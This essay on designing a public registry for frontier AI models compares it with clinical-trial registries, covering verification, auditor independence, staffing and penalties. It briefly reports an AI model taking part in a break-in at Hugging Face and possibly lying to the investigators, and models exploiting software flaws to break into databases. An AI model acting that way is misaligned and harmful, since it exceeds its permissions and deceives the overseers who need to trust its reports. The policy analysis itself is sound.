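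European sponsors are probably no more careless than American ones, given how many first submissions fail review in the United States. But American registry staff, unlike their European counterparts, send poor entries back.

Nobody in Europe clearly has that job. The European Medicines Agency told the campaigners in July 2026 that it shares responsibility for ensuring adequate content with the member states and the European Commission, which allows each to wait for the others. TranspariMED says a European check would need a decision on whether the agency or national regulators would do it, changes to CTIS to support the reviews, and money for staff. It also sent letters asking national regulators whether they check that results documents meet the legal minimum.

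The agency plans to require results in a structured numerical format, but it has not announced a date or said whether anyone will check the data. With a structured format, the registry could automatically reject entries that omit the number of participants, but this wouldn't stop a sponsor from entering the wrong number.

The EU's AI Office could end up in the same position, because companies that sign the code of practice also send the office their risk reports as documents. A registry law should name one office that must read every entry and can send it back.

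### False data that add up

If a doctor running a blood pressure trial invented 40 patients who all improved, the entry would pass the American review as long as the totals added up, the units were correct and the sponsor explained every scale. It might even pass more easily than an honest trial with messy data. In the notice it drafted for unfinished entries, the library warns readers that its staff "do not verify the scientific validity or relevance" of what sponsors submit.

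Medicine relies on other institutions to catch invented patients. FDA inspectors can visit a hospital and compare the reported data with patient records, which would expose the fabrication. They can visit only a small share of trial sites, so the main benefit may be that the possibility of a visit deters fraud.

Ethics committees approve a trial's protocol before the trial starts and keep a copy on file. This gives an independent record of the plan, which Chan and colleagues used to detect changed outcomes in Danish trials. But the committees don't usually check the resulting data.

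Drug-approval files allow the most thorough checks. A company seeking approval has to give regulators far more than a summary, and the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. The European Medicines Agency also publishes clinical data from approval applications so that outside researchers can reassess them. These files don't cover drugs that companies abandon before applying, or most university trials.

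AI has no established equivalent of any of these. The closest thing to a patient's record is a test log, which shows everything the model did. The developer controls the log, and no outsider has a routine right to read it.

Some other registries include inspections. McKernon and colleagues describe the American registry of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, where inspectors confirm what each laboratory has disclosed and officials run background checks on key people. The US nuclear regulator keeps a registry of products containing radioactive material and regularly inspects their manufacturers. Both registries cover a limited number of sites, as an AI registry would.

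### Who could confirm each entry about a model

Different people hold the evidence for different fields.

| Entry | Who could confirm it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Company, owners, contacts | Officials, using company records and a test call | Very little |
| Names in use and sellers | The companies that sell the model | Private deals |
| Training compute | The cloud provider, or an auditor if the developer owns its data centre | The exact figure |
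| Types of training data | An auditor who reads samples | Whether the data include a small amount of an undeclared type |
| Parent of a distilled model | The parent's developer, from its usage records | Distillation through hidden accounts |
| Date of the evaluation plan | The registry | Whether the developer had already run the tests in private |
| Test results | Government institutes, outside testers, auditors with the logs | Whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities |
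| Safeguards by version | Outside testers | Versions made for a few customers |
| Internal use and permissions | An auditor with access logs; staff | Use on systems without logs |
| Security of weights | An auditor who tests the defences | Whether someone already has a copy |
| Incidents | Victims, other companies, staff | Incidents that only the developer's machines recorded |
| AI-run research | An auditor, for how many outputs people reviewed | Whether the reviewers understood what they approved |

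Compute is one of the easier technical entries to check, but the evidence is still rough. Larkmoor declared 8×10^25 operations for Heron's first training run, which took 90 days. Suppose its cloud provider, Tarn Cloud, confirms billing Larkmoor for 26,000 chips over that period, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they worked at 40% of capacity, the total would match Larkmoor's figure. At 30% it would be 6×10^25, and at 50% it would be about 10^26, which is New York's threshold.

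An auditor could therefore use Tarn's bill to catch a figure that was wrong by a factor of three, but not to tell whether Larkmoor was above or below the New York threshold. That would require the training logs, which record how fast the chips actually ran.

A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could rerun a test, but chance variation would make a false result hard to prove. If Heron 1.1 takes over 11 of 40 networks on average, and the networks are equally hard and independent, two properly conducted runs will differ by five or more networks about a quarter of the time. So if Larkmoor reported 11 and an outside tester got 6, that would not show that Larkmoor was wrong. Nor could a tester who got 11 prove that Larkmoor had falsely reported 9 to stay within its limit.

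Reading the logs is more reliable. Test 4 allows five attempts on each network, so an auditor has at most 200 attempts to examine and can count the successes directly. Larkmoor could send the registry a digital fingerprint of each day's logs while the test is running, which would expose any later edits. Outside testers would still be useful for finding abilities that Larkmoor's engineers had missed.

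To check an entry about safety procedures, an auditor has to compare what the company wrote with what its staff did. Larkmoor wrote in its record that only vetted customers get help with hacking. An auditor could pick 50 of those customers at random and ask for the vetting paperwork, or try to sign up under a false name.

Omissions are the hardest to catch, because an auditor can't ask for the log of a test that nobody has mentioned. Suppose Larkmoor's engineers ran test 4 privately a week before filing the plan, saw a score of 11 and chose the remaining details with that in mind. The engineers are the most likely to reveal this. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A registry law should protect anyone who reports a false or missing entry, including contractors,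 and the registry should be able to take these reports directly.

For now, nobody outside a company can reliably confirm that it ran no earlier tests, that it made a real effort to bring out a model's abilities, or that a huge training dataset contains nothing of a certain kind. These entries are still worth having, because a developer that signs a false statement takes a legal risk it could have avoided by saying nothing. But the registry should show who has confirmed each entry and when, with "developer's statement" as the default label. Customers would then be less likely to mistake a registration number for approval.

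### What Carnegie, Brussels and the White House propose

On 10 November 2026, the day New York's portal opened, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting California's AI law into practice. The guide begins with an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Models have already caused harm by exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases.

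*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out the approach of using the law to produce evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say about the risks and about how well the practices work.

Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape how it manages AI for years. Officials must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed the companies' safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The group also thinks these questions will matter to governments that don't copy California's approach, because many will want to know that a company has properly tested a model before allowing its release.

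Singer and colleagues say the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The case for gathering evidence first is persuasive, but officials can verify only specific claims. An auditor can check each item in a registered plan that specifies 40 networks, five attempts and a limit of 10, but has almost nothing to check in a framework that promises "rigorous cyber testing." California's law also doesn't require an outside audit, so verification still depends on institutions that are only starting to form.

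Some of those institutions are already planned. In August 2026, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by 1 January 2028, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

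The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has to publish the standards. That may be harmless, since an audit takes months to set up. But a company could sign a contract in December for a narrow audit and argue in February that it had met its commitment.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, can issue an alert about a specific risk from a model, which activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents.

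These powers resemble a drug inspector's more than a registry reviewer's, because officials decide what to look at. They could use a registry to decide where to start. Without one, they have to find out what tests exist before they can ask for the logs.

Audits also differ widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The registry should record the level of each audit so that readers don't mistake a brief review for a full investigation.

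### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it next year. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about the pitfalls of AI audits, though California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory.

The inquiry into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how dependent an outside investigator can be on the company it is investigating. OpenAI gave METR, which carried out the inquiry, about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR used one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

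OpenAI could have made METR's inquiry much harder by declining to pay for it. This doesn't mean the findings were wrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote them up, was frank about the method and called it a "slop-vestigation".

One option is to certify auditors, as in Senate Bill 813. Certification can keep out incompetent auditors and punish dishonest ones by removing their certificates, but by itself it doesn't change who hires them. McKernon and colleagues go further and would have governments oversee the registry directly, with as little outsourcing as possible. That would remove the commercial pressure, but governments would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want.

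It would be better if outside auditors still did the checking but the company did not choose them. New York already charges large developers a share of its oversight office's running costs. The office could collect audit fees in the same way, assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor directly. The auditor could then report a false entry without risking the loss of a client. Developers would reasonably worry about showing their secrets to an auditor they did not choose, so they should be able to object to one that also works for a competitor.

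The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that investigators are relying on "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a severe lack of human time. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Skilled people also move between the companies and the bodies that monitor them. The Carnegie guide discloses that, since working on it, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

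One response is to let AI do most of the reading, as METR did, but with better precautions. The auditor could use a model from a different company and have people read a random sample of the same messages without seeing the model's conclusions. If the people and the model often disagreed, the auditor would know not to rely on the model. Governments can also share experts, as the EU does with its scientific panel. A registry with fixed fields reduces the need for experts, because people with ordinary audit training can check contracts, dates and customer records.

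### How many people a registry would need

ClinicalTrials.gov had 16 staff in 2007, before it collected results, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM Resources for ClinicalTrials.gov* (2008). By 2020 it had about 57, including contractors. An AI registry would receive far fewer entries, but each would take longer to check.

The estimate below is for a registry with ten developers that together release a hundred model versions a year. It assumes that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. At that rate, the American registry's 39 reviewers and support staff spent an average of about 2.4 hours per new submission. AI entries are less standard, so the estimate allows about five times as long for each plan and each set of results. It allows seven hours for comparing results with the plan, the time the Oxford team needed for its slowest trials. The other figures are guesses.

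| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading entries for gaps and contradictions | 25 hours per version, including corrections | 2,500 |
| Comparing results with the plan and system card | 7 hours per version | 700 |
| Reading test logs, rerunning a test and checking compute | 20 versions, at 150 hours each | 3,000 |
| Visiting developers | 10 visits, at 200 hours each | 2,000 |
| Following up incidents and reports from staff | 20 cases, at 40 hours each | 800 |
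| Total | | 9,000 |

That is five full-time jobs. The office would also need a manager, a lawyer, a security specialist and two software engineers, for a total of ten people.

The number of staff needed depends mostly on how many versions get the deep check. The table assumes one in five, chosen partly at random and including at least one from each developer. Deep-checking all hundred would add 12,000 hours and bring the staff to about 17. Dropping the deep checks and the visits would leave about seven people, but they would do only what the American reviewers do, and a developer whose false numbers were consistent would pass.

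If each of the ten reviewers cost $300,000 a year, nearly twice what the library paid per reviewer in 2020, salaries would come to $3 million. Rerunning tests might add $1 million in computing. Ten developers splitting the $4 million would each pay $400,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold. METR's single inquiry used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, so the office would also need a reserve for a year in which something goes badly wrong.

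## Setting penalties that will be used

Larkmoor filed its last result for Heron 1.1 nineteen days late, and the only consequence was a label in the registry. A label is probably enough for a company that eventually files, but a registry also needs a penalty for companies that never do. American law has had such a penalty for clinical trials since 2007. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $15,000 a day for missing results, but by mid-2026 it had not fined anyone.

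### From a reminder to a fine

The FDA's *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020) describes the procedure. The agency usually begins with a Pre-Notice, a letter telling the sponsor that a trial appears to break the rules and asking it to fix the problem within 30 days. Staff then review the record again. If they decide the sponsor broke the law, the agency must issue a Notice of Noncompliance. It posts the Notice on its website, and NIH adds a warning to the trial's public record. The sponsor gets another 30 days to correct the problem, after which the agency "generally intends" to seek a fine.

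The statute allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues after the second 30 days. Inflation adjustments have raised both limits to $15,107, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* (2026). The White House budget office cancelled the next round of increases (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), so that should still be the current figure. A sponsor that failed to comply for a year would owe up to about $5.5 million.

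To collect a penalty, the FDA has to file a formal complaint. A sponsor that doesn't answer within 30 days owes the amount the agency requested. A sponsor that does answer is entitled to a hearing and can appeal, first to a board at the Department of Health and Human Services and then to a federal court.

In 2026 the FDA added a gentler first step. On 30 March it sent reminders with no legal force, which it described as "an extra step" before it considered regulatory action.

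In October the agency went further and sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) describes them with a phrase that could mean either a Pre-Notice or a Notice. Duchesnay's letter was probably a formal Notice, because the company had already received a Pre-Notice, signed on 17 March. Addex's letter could have been either.

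Duchesnay's case shows how slowly the steps follow one another. Its trial tested a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results in the registry's system by June 2022 but never completed the submission. The Pre-Notice came almost four years later, and the October letter about seven months after that.

| Step | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | More than 2,200 recipients | 30 March 2026 |
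| Pre-Notice | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of Noncompliance | 8 | 2021 to mid-2026 |
| Fine | 0 | 2007 to mid-2026 |

The counts of Pre-Notices and Notices come from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm McDermott, confirms that the FDA had imposed no fines by April. The fines column is also empty in the FDA's own table, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*. If both October letters were Notices, the total is now ten.

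The Oxford researchers who track overdue trials also keep a running total of the fines the government could have imposed. By December 2021 the total had reached $26 billion, according to UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator* (2021). No agency would collect that much, but the figure gives an idea of how far enforcement had fallen short of what the law allowed.

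### Why the fines stayed unused

In February 2023 a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), petitioned the agency for stronger enforcement, new guidance on priorities and a public list of Pre-Notices (UAEM, 2023). It suggested at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, more than the agency sent in total in the 13 years to spring 2026.

When the FDA (2024) replied a year later, it had already begun to publish the Pre-Notices, but it refused to commit to a number of letters or promise any fines. It pointed out that the Supreme Court leaves enforcement decisions to an agency's "absolute discretion". The campaigners therefore couldn't force the agency to impose fines, but this doesn't explain why the agency preferred not to.

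The practical reasons are more informative. Software can't reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential files on each one, and the agency needs its compliance staff for other work, such as reviewing inspection reports. A fine also takes far more effort than a letter, because the agency must prove the violation, gather evidence and witnesses, and be ready for a hearing and two appeals. Fines start at $15,107, which is too little to justify a year of a lawyer's time.

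The uniform amount may also discourage officials from imposing the fine, though the reply doesn't mention this. The eight Notices went to five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors. A fine of $15,107 a day would bankrupt most doctors within months but have little effect on a large drug company. Officials may well hesitate to use a penalty that would ruin the people they are most likely to catch.

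The agency's main defence is that it rarely needs fines because its letters work. Some evidence supports this. Ramachandran and colleagues analysed 57 Pre-Notices and found that the median time to submitting the missing information was 22 days, RAPS reported. By December 2023 the agency had sent five Notices and resolved all five cases. One concerned the company Accuitis, which received a Pre-Notice in October 2020 and a Notice nine months later. It then filed within 30 days, according to Chapman, a writer on drug regulation.

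A median of 22 days is short given that some of these sponsors had been late for years. It suggests that a legal threat from a named official works better than the friendly emails in the 2014 experiment, after which about three-quarters of the trials still had no results. But the FDA chose which sponsors to write to, and nobody compared them with similar sponsors that got no letter. The FDA also closed some cases without results because the company no longer existed.

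The bigger weakness is that few sponsors ever get a letter. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024), the agency sent 39 Pre-Notices in 2023. Thousands of trials were probably overdue at the time. Although the letters work on nearly every sponsor that receives one, most results will still be missing if the agency sends so few.

The agency also said that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with its own later estimate that 29.6% of trials had no results. One likely explanation is that inspectors mostly visit companies that are applying to test or sell a product, and those companies have good reason to keep their records in order. Inspectors rarely visit sponsors that have dropped a drug.

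Whether letters are enough depends partly on why results go missing. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think this happens in a limited number of cases. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. If they are right, a reminder will fix most cases but do little about deliberately suppressed results, whose absence misleads doctors most.

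### What a fine is worth when nobody expects it

The expected penalty for not filing is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that is less than what a company gains by not filing, the fine won't deter a company that thinks only about money.

The chance of a fine for an overdue clinical trial is close to zero. With 39 Pre-Notices a year and about 3,000 overdue trials, a sponsor has a 1.3% chance of getting a Pre-Notice in a given year. Eight of 232 Pre-Notices, or 3.4%, led to a Notice. None of the eight Notices led to a fine, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 31%. Multiplying these three rates gives a rough estimate of 0.014%, or one chance in 7,000. For a full year's fine of $5.5 million, the expected penalty is about $770.

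That figure is a high estimate, since it assumes the highest fine rate consistent with the FDA's record. The National Library of Medicine put the cost of sponsors' time at just under $100 an hour, so $770 would pay for about eight hours' work. Preparing a full set of results almost certainly takes longer.

Even $770 overstates the risk for an attentive sponsor. It can ignore the deadline, wait for a Pre-Notice, file within the 30 days, and in practice pay nothing. The law allows a fine for a violation that the sponsor has already corrected, but the agency takes corrections into account and has never sought such a fine. A registry can avoid this incentive to wait by counting the penalty from the original due date, regardless of when an official notices the violation.

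### What the AI laws can charge

The last column of the table shows the largest penalty each law would allow against Larkmoor, which has annual revenue of $2 billion.

| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | For Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | No current disclosure statement, or false information left uncorrected | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $365,000 a year (0.018% of revenue) |
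| New York, rest of the RAISE Act | Failure to publish or report, false statements, breaking its own safety framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million (0.05%), then $3 million (0.15%) |
| California | Similar failures | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million (0.05%) |
| EU, Article 101 of the AI Act | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models, including withholding documents or supplying false ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | $60 million (3%) |

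The New York and California figures for reporting failures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators cut New York's limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million when they rewrote the law in 2026.

New York's registration fine of $1,000 a day is tiny for the companies it covers. Larkmoor takes in that much every 16 seconds, and a developer at the law's $500 million threshold would lose only 0.07% of its revenue by staying off the register for a year. Section 1428 also bans operating without a current statement, but in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, the only penalties the section itself attaches to a breach are the daily fine and the unpaid costs. It allows other penalties under the same act but doesn't name them.

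A small fine can still be useful if companies are sure they will have to pay it. If DIGIT imposed the $365,000 fine in nine out of ten cases, the expected penalty would be $328,500. The Commission's $60 million maximum would have the same expected value if the Commission imposed it in full in about one in every 180 cases. Officials should consider this when choosing between a small fine that is easy to impose and a huge one that takes years of litigation.

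But a penalty that is too low won't deter a developer even when it is certain. If Larkmoor expected to lose $10 million in sales by publishing a bad hacking score, it would save money by withholding the score and paying $365,000, or even $3 million, every time. Of the penalties in the table, only the EU's could deter it, and only if it thought the chance of paying the full $60 million was above one in six. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so nobody can estimate that chance yet.

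### People who can refuse to deal

The most successful penalty in the history of trial registration was the journal editors' refusal, starting in 2005, to consider unregistered trials. The editors acted as gatekeepers, third parties who won't deal with unregistered work. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* that December, Deborah Zarin and two colleagues reported that registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% in five months, from 13,153 in May to 22,714 in October. The editors' rule very probably caused most of the increase, because its deadlines fell in July and September and no new federal duty to register came into force in that period.

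Editors could enforce trial registration because researchers need to publish and an editor can reject a paper without a hearing, a witness or an appeal. Researchers also knew before starting the work that editors would reject unregistered trials, whereas a fine comes years after the decision it is supposed to influence.

The method had limits. Companies left the primary outcome blank for 24% of the 2,670 studies they registered between May and October, which means many sponsors did only the minimum needed to get past the editors. The rule also depended on editors turning away unregistered trials, and they didn't check carefully. Mathieu and colleagues later found that 28% of published trials in three specialties had no registration.

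Funders have used the same kind of pressure. Britain's Medical Research Council got nearly all its trials registered after it began suspending payments, and American law lets federal agencies withhold grants from sponsors that break the reporting rules. The FDA told the petitioners that it coordinates with NIH over late NIH-funded trials. But neither editors nor funders can pressure a company that pays for its own trial, dislikes the result and doesn't want to publish.

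AI developers don't depend on journals or research grants. They do depend on several groups that could ask for a registry number.

Cloud providers could act earliest, by refusing to start a very large training run until the developer had opened a record. They see roughly how much computing each customer uses, and they could catch models that developers never mean to release. But they have no control over developers with their own data centres. The biggest cloud companies also build competing models, so a rival would have reason to complain if it lost its computing over a disputed registration.

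Government buyers can enforce registration without a new institution. A health service or defence ministry could require in its contracts that every model it buys have a complete record, and declining to sign a contract requires less procedure than imposing a fine. The pressure is strongest before the purchase, because once a department has built its work around a model, officials will find reasons to overlook a missing test.

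Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they have a financial interest in what the record contains as well as in whether it exists. An insurer that covers a hospital's use of an AI agent would want to see the agent's hacking score before setting a price. But insurers have few past losses on which to base their prices, and the richest developers can cover their own risks without a policy.

Business customers are the most numerous group, and the one on which the fullest proposal relies.

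### Requiring customers to use registered models

McKernon and colleagues would make this kind of refusal a legal duty and fine customers who fail to check that a qualifying model is registered. They wanted this duty to be the main way of enforcing the registry, with fines on developers secondary. Officials would keep a searchable public list, give each model an identifier and issue digital certificates like those that let a browser confirm a website's identity. The duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give customers time to learn about it.

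They compare it to existing duties. Banks must verify their customers' identities. American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers can face penalties for knowingly hiring people who have no right to work.

An unregistered developer could lose much more from customers refusing to buy than from a fine, and no official would have to win a case first. Larkmoor earns about $5.5 million a day. If customers accounting for 1% of its sales stopped buying until it registered, it would lose about $55,000 a day, or 55 times New York's fine.

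The rule works mainly by having customers put economic pressure on developers. McKernon and colleagues also argue that it needs less public enforcement because it spreads the work across the market, but this is only partly right. If some customers ignore the rule, officials have to find and fine them, and there are far more customers than developers. A regulator overseeing a few dozen developers also doesn't need customers to tell it which ones haven't registered.

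The rule also wouldn't affect a model that a company uses only in-house. The OpenAI research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in had no customers who could have refused it. Even when a model does have customers, they often don't know which model a product uses. A hospital that buys Quill Assistant from the fictional Quillmark may not know that the product runs on Heron 1.1.

Another problem is that a registration number shows only that a record exists. Larkmoor could register Heron, get its certificate and never file any results, and every customer that checked would still be told the model was fine. The certificate would need to show the current state of the record, with a separate warning for overdue results.

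The proposal works best if the duty to check that a model is registered falls only on government buyers and on companies that resell models or build products on them. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting ordinary users would be a waste of effort. They also expect large customers to ask developers for a contractual guarantee of registration. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a customer can use its own lawyers to claim damages if the guarantee is false. Existing customers should get several months' notice before they have to stop using a model, because a hospital, for example, can't replace one overnight.

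### Four penalties and the hearing each one needs

Governments generally can't take someone's property without telling them why and giving them a fair chance to reply. American lawyers call this principle due process, and it is why the FDA's fines involve so many stages. It applies differently to each penalty a registry might use.

An automatic daily fine starts when a deadline passes, without an official having to impose it. McKernon and colleagues mention a British precedent, the register of overseas entities at Companies House, where a company can face a daily penalty until it complies. Automatic fines address the FDA's shortage of staff and treat a famous company like any other. The objection is that companies would be fined before anyone had heard their side, sometimes by mistake. A developer might have filed on time but lost the entry to a fault in the registry, or might dispute that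 the law covers its model.

Penalties should be automatic only when the registry's own records show the violation. If Larkmoor's own plan lists a test, the due date has passed and the result is blank, there is little to dispute. Larkmoor could still ask for a hearing within 30 days and get its money back if it won. If a developer has never registered, officials have to establish that the law applies to it, so New York's rule requiring notice and a hearing before a penalty makes sense in that case.

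Daily fines can also rise over time, which gives a company that has already decided to be late a growing reason to comply. A drug company that keeps breaking the rules of an FDA safety programme for a risky medicine faces a fine of up to $377,701 for the first 30 days after written notice. The limit doubles every 30 days until it reaches about $1.5 million per period. After 90 days the total could be $2.6 million, compared with $1.4 million at the rate for missing trial results.

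Fines scaled to turnover, meaning a company's yearly revenue, avoid the FDA's problem of setting one amount for both doctors and multinationals. McKernon and colleagues favour them because AI developers range from small academic teams to giant companies. Their examples include Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine in 2009, which was 4.6% of turnover, and the $4.3 billion in US penalties that Volkswagen agreed to in 2017, roughly 2% of a year's turnover. But Pfizer was penalised for promoting drugs for unapproved uses and Volkswagen for cheating on emissions tests, not for filing a form late.

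A company facing a fine that large will contest every point, and it should be able to. A judge would want to know whether the breach was deliberate, how much harm it did, and whether the revenue of a huge parent company should count when a small AI division missed a deadline. These questions take years to settle. Fines set at a very large percentage of revenue therefore suit lies and deliberate concealment, where the facts justify a long case. A daily fine can include a tiny percentage of revenue, because calculating it requires only last year's accounts.

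Public naming costs almost nothing. The FDA has published its Pre-Notices since December 2023 to encourage sponsors to comply, and the Bennett Institute names overdue sponsors without any official power. Naming can also lead to other losses for the company. McDermott warns that a company that praised its drug to investors while withholding bad results could face claims of securities fraud. A publicly traded AI developer that called its model thoroughly tested could face similar claims if the registry showed three blank results.

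Publicity can't be undone. A Pre-Notice means only that a sponsor *appears* to have broken the rules, but readers may miss the qualification, and a share price can fall within minutes of a mistaken accusation. A registry can reduce this risk by publishing a fact, such as "no result filed by 1 December", and using words like "violation" only after a hearing. It should also print the developer's explanation next to that statement.

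A bar on release is the strongest of the four, and it takes effect when the developer most wants something from the regulator. Drug law has a mild version, in which a company applying to sell a drug must certify that it has met the registry's requirements for the trials behind its application. Knowingly submitting a false certification is itself a violation.

For an AI developer, a wrongly imposed bar could cost more than any fine in the New York law. Larkmoor might lose a six-month lead over a competitor because of a clerical error, and no later ruling would restore it. A bar also brings a registry closest to a licensing system, which is what critics of registration fear. For these reasons, officials may never dare to impose one, in which case it would deter companies no better than the FDA's fines have.

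A bar on release is usable if it is narrow. It should apply only to new versions, so that existing customers keep their service. Only a missing entry should trigger it, never the contents of an entry, and it should end automatically on the day the developer files. The developer should also have enough warning to get a hearing before the bar begins.

### A scale for Larkmoor

The four penalties can work as steps, with the fastest procedure for the smallest consequence.

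| Trigger | Consequence | Hearing | For Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day late | Public "overdue" label | None, but the developer can add an explanation | Label |
| More than 30 late days in a calendar year | Automatic daily fine of 0.001% of annual revenue | On request, with a refund if the developer wins | $20,000 a day |
| One result more than 60 days late | No release of new versions until the developer files it | On request, before day 60 | Next version waits |
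| False entry or deliberate concealment | Up to 3% of annual revenue | Full hearing and appeal | Up to $60 million |

The yearly allowance of 30 late days is meant for ordinary disorganization, which Wicks and Clissold think causes most failures. A developer has one allowance for all its results, so it can't treat every deadline as a month later than it is. The 30 days, the 60 days and the percentages are starting points that officials should adjust.

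Larkmoor used 19 of its late days for 2028 on test 7, so it paid nothing. Suppose it releases its next model, Heron 2, on 1 June that year without filing the hacking result, which is due the same day. The label appears on 2 June. Larkmoor has 11 late days left, so the fine begins on 13 June, and from 1 August it can't release another version. If it files on 1 September, the result is 92 days late and Larkmoor owes 81 days of fines, or $1.62 million. That is more than New York's maximum for a first violation, and it applies without anyone having to decide to bring a case.

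Any penalty for silence also makes lying more tempting. Larkmoor could have stopped the fine on 13 June by submitting an invented score. Under the staffing estimate for a registry of ten developers, auditors would examine one version in five. If they caught every false score they examined and the courts imposed the full $60 million, the expected cost of lying would be $12 million. A full year of silence would cost Larkmoor $6.7 million in fines if it had its full allowance. But if auditors missed half of the false scores they examined, the expected cost of lying would fall to $6 million. A dishonest company would then be better off inventing a score, especially since doing so would also lift the bar on its next release. The registry could remove much of this temptation by auditing every result submitted after a fine has started.

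## Deciding who sees the record and linking registries

Auditors can check whether Larkmoor's scores are true, but someone also has to check whether the registry's staff are doing their jobs. In medicine, outsiders have done much of this checking, which was possible only because trial registries are public.

### What outsiders found in public trial records

Congress and the journal editors pressed for public registries to help patients and readers. Making the records public also lets outsiders monitor regulators, an unintended effect that has become one of the most useful.

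Many of medicine's compliance figures come from people with no official role. DeVito and colleagues counted the missing American trial results more than six years before the FDA announced its own figure, and Bruckner's team opened European results documents that regulators had apparently never read. Neither team needed a subpoena or the regulator's permission to do this work.

Publicity has not been enough to get trial results filed. Reporting in the United States did not improve while a public tracker was running, but publicity did let people outside the government see that enforcement was failing.

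### Delays and redactions in the EU's register

The EU's newer register, CTIS, at first let sponsors delay publishing some data and documents for up to seven years after a trial ended. This was meant to protect personal data and commercial secrets, according to EMA's *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)*.

Sponsors had to choose these delays, and what to black out, when they first applied to run the trial. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* criticises the system for having no way to revise those choices later and no specific guidelines for the national regulators who had to accept them. It argues that confidentiality became the rule in practice. Pink Sheet's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* reports that some sponsors blacked out whole pages, and describes concerns about how little national regulators objected.

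The website also had faults. *Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation* supported having a trial's whole file in one place, but reported that 11 months after its release the public site still mixed current documents with superseded ones, so a reader could easily have mistaken an old protocol for the one in force.

Revised rules that took effect on 18 June 2024 replaced the delays sponsors could request with a fixed timetable, which EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) sets out. The timetable differs mainly between early trials in adults and later trials.

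| Information | Phase 1 and similar trials in adults | Phase 2, 3 and 4 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Title, sponsor, medical condition, trial sites | At the first national decision on the application | At the first national decision |
| Recruitment status | As soon as the sponsor reports it | As soon as the sponsor reports it |
| Protocol | 30 months after the trial ends in the EU | At the first national decision |
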